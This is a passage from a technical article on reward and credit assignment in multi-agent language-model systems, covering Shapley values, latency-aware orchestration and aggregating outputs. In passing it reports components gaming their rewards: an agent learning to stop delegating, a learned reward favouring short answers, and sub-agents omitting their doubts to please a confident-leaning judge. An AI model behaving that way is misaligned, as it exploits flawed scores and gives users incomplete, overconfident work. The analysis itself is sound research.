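| Task and model size | Single agent | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
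| Mathematics, 8 billion | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.2% on search, but most of it comes from the 7-billion-parameter system with separate weights. Under GRPO, that system learned never to call its search agent, much like the orchestrators that stop delegating. The gain across the other three search comparisons is about 5%. Gains in mathematics are more even and average 5.6%.

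#### Shapley values

Difference rewards can give no credit for useful work when components duplicate each other. Suppose two sub-agents find the same fact, which adds 10 points to the report's score. Removing either sub-agent leaves the score unchanged, so both get a difference reward of zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages the value a component adds over every order in which the components could join the team. Each sub-agent adds 10 points when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so each gets 5.

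Shapley values can create a worse incentive than difference rewards, even though they look fairer. Suppose each search also subtracts 4 points from the system's total. The system does best when only one sub-agent searches, for a total of 6. If each sub-agent receives its Shapley value minus the 4 points for its own search, the second one gains 1 point by searching too, and the total falls to 2. Under a difference reward, the second search would reduce that sub-agent's reward by 4 points. But if a developer uses difference rewards to tune both sub-agents at once, each may be tuned to stop searching on the assumption that the other will continue.

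Exact Shapley values also require a score for every subset of components. With ten components, that is 1,024 combinations per task, compared with 11 for difference rewards, so developers usually have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists Shapley-based credit among the newer methods for language-model agents. Credit for individual messages, based on what would have happened otherwise, is rarer still, and only one of the 84 works in the survey's collection explicitly estimates it.

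### Reducing delay without losing accuracy

A uniform penalty for time can discourage useful work that delays nobody. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) addresses this with LAMaS, which trains an orchestrator to choose which steps to run for each question. Training minimises a weighted sum of delay and expense while keeping average accuracy above the level the same orchestrator reaches when trained without a penalty for delay.

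The reward for a step o is

R(o) = λ_S·S/S₀ − λ_t·w(o)·T − λ_c·C,

where S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, S₀ is the floor, T is the total delay and C is the expense. The weight λ_S rises whenever accuracy falls below the floor and drops when accuracy is above it. This saves the developer from guessing how many seconds a right answer is worth.

The factor w(o) shifts the delay penalty towards the steps that cause the delay. It equals the length of the longest path through the step, divided by T. If a run takes 50 seconds and the longest path through a step takes 20, the step receives 40% of the penalty. This is better than a uniform penalty but still too much, because removing the step wouldn't make the run faster. A difference reward would give the step no delay penalty.

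LAMaS also has a small controller that can stop a run early, for example when the answers so far agree. The table compares the full method with an orchestrator trained without a penalty for delay, and with one that has a simple penalty but no floor, path weighting or controller. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Benchmark | No penalty for delay | Simple penalty | Full method |
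|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6%, 15.8 s | 91.9%, 15.5 s | 93.7%, 11.7 s |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7%, 35.6 s | 93.1%, 31.8 s | 95.4%, 21.0 s |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.2%, 35.3 s | 52.0%, 34.3 s | 53.3%, 28.4 s |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 66.3%, 22.5 s | 60.9%, 20.9 s | 66.3%, 14.8 s |

A developer might add a local objective like the simple penalty without much thought. It reduced the time by only 2% to 11%, and accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 points lower than with the full method. Some of these differences are close to the variation between runs, but they are all in the same direction.

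Shi and colleagues also report that LAMaS was 55.6% to 75.6% faster than MaAS, the most accurate earlier system they tested. Much of that advantage must come from changes other than the penalty for delay, since the version without the penalty was already faster than MaAS on every benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, MaAS took 48.1 seconds and the version without the penalty took 15.8. The full method reduced delay by 19% to 41% compared with that version. Training the controller takes some extra computation, because the developer has to run every selected step to completion on the training questions.

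### Narrow rewards and combined outputs

Sometimes a developer can leave the local objectives narrow and combine the results. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when this produces outputs that no single reward could. In its model, several copies of one language model each maximise a reward that the developer chooses, and the developer combines their outputs. The rewards can refer only to broad features of an output, which represents the limits of prompting.

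Suppose a developer wants a reading list of theoretical and experimental papers, without surveys, but can only reward "coverage of theory" and "coverage of experiments". A theoretical paper adds 1 point to coverage of theory, an experimental paper adds 1 point to coverage of experiments, and a survey adds 0.8 to both. A copy rewarded for both can replace one paper of each kind with two surveys and raise both scores from 1 to 1.6, so no reward based on these two features will make a single copy produce the list the developer wants. But a copy rewarded only for theory will choose theoretical papers, since 1 is more than 0.8, and a copy rewarded only for experiments will choose experimental ones, so the developer can get the desired list by joining theirs.

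This is an example of support expansion, where the combined output includes more kinds of content than the individual outputs. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan identify two other ways in which combining outputs can help. In feasibility expansion, the combination is something no copy could produce. For example, if every copy invents a few references but each invents different ones, keeping only the references that appear on every list removes the invented ones. In binding set contraction, each output is at the limit of what the model can do in some respect, but the combined output is not.

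They prove that if a way of combining outputs does none of these things, a single copy could have produced every output it gives the developer, under some reward. Doing one of them isn't always enough, and they also derive stricter conditions that determine exactly when combining helps. They illustrate all three with language models that generate lists of references.

The copies in this model don't affect each other's rewards, so there is no game between them. The result is more relevant to sub-agents that search in parallel than to components that share a context window, but it shows that replacing narrow objectives with an imprecise broad one can make the output worse.

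### Imperfect scores, changing components and simpler rules

All these repairs depend on a system score or an estimate of harm, and either can be wrong. In Optimas, one learned reward came to give short answers higher scores, and the tuned prompt limited the length of the component's output. Wu and colleagues link this to the system's measure, F1, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer and penalises extra ones. Short answers may score well on F1, but a user might want an explanation. Similarly, if a judge gives confident reports higher scores, a difference reward will give more credit to sub-agents that leave out their doubts. Aligning components more closely with a flawed score can make the result worse, because every component is then rewarded for exploiting the same flaw.

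A repair may also stop working when the components change. In the earlier example, a component loses 5 points by condensing its output. With two components, a charge of 2 correctly leads it to pass on raw text. With five components, its raw output does 10 points of harm in total, so it should condense. But it still gains 1 point by passing on raw text, because it avoids the 5-point loss and loses only 2 points to its own raw text and 2 to the charge. The charge should now be 8, the harm to the other four components. A new model that loses fewer points by condensing, or a larger context window, could make the charge unnecessary. Recalculating difference rewards accounts for such changes, and Optimas updates its rewards, but both need more runs.

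A developer whose system has two or three components and takes little compute to run may do better to tune every component on the system's score. The developer then doesn't have to estimate harms, and the noise from other components is still small. Tuning this way gets harder as the system grows. On product recommendation, Wu and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, which learned from the system's final score. REINFORCE scored 21.9, compared with 24.2 for Optimas, and needed more than three times as much data.

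Quotas work well when the right amount of a shared resource is fairly stable and easy to measure, as with retries or simultaneous requests. They work less well for length, because a length limit encourages components to truncate their outputs. A developer who limits length could let the component request more space for warnings and doubts, and check a sample of shortened outputs against the originals.
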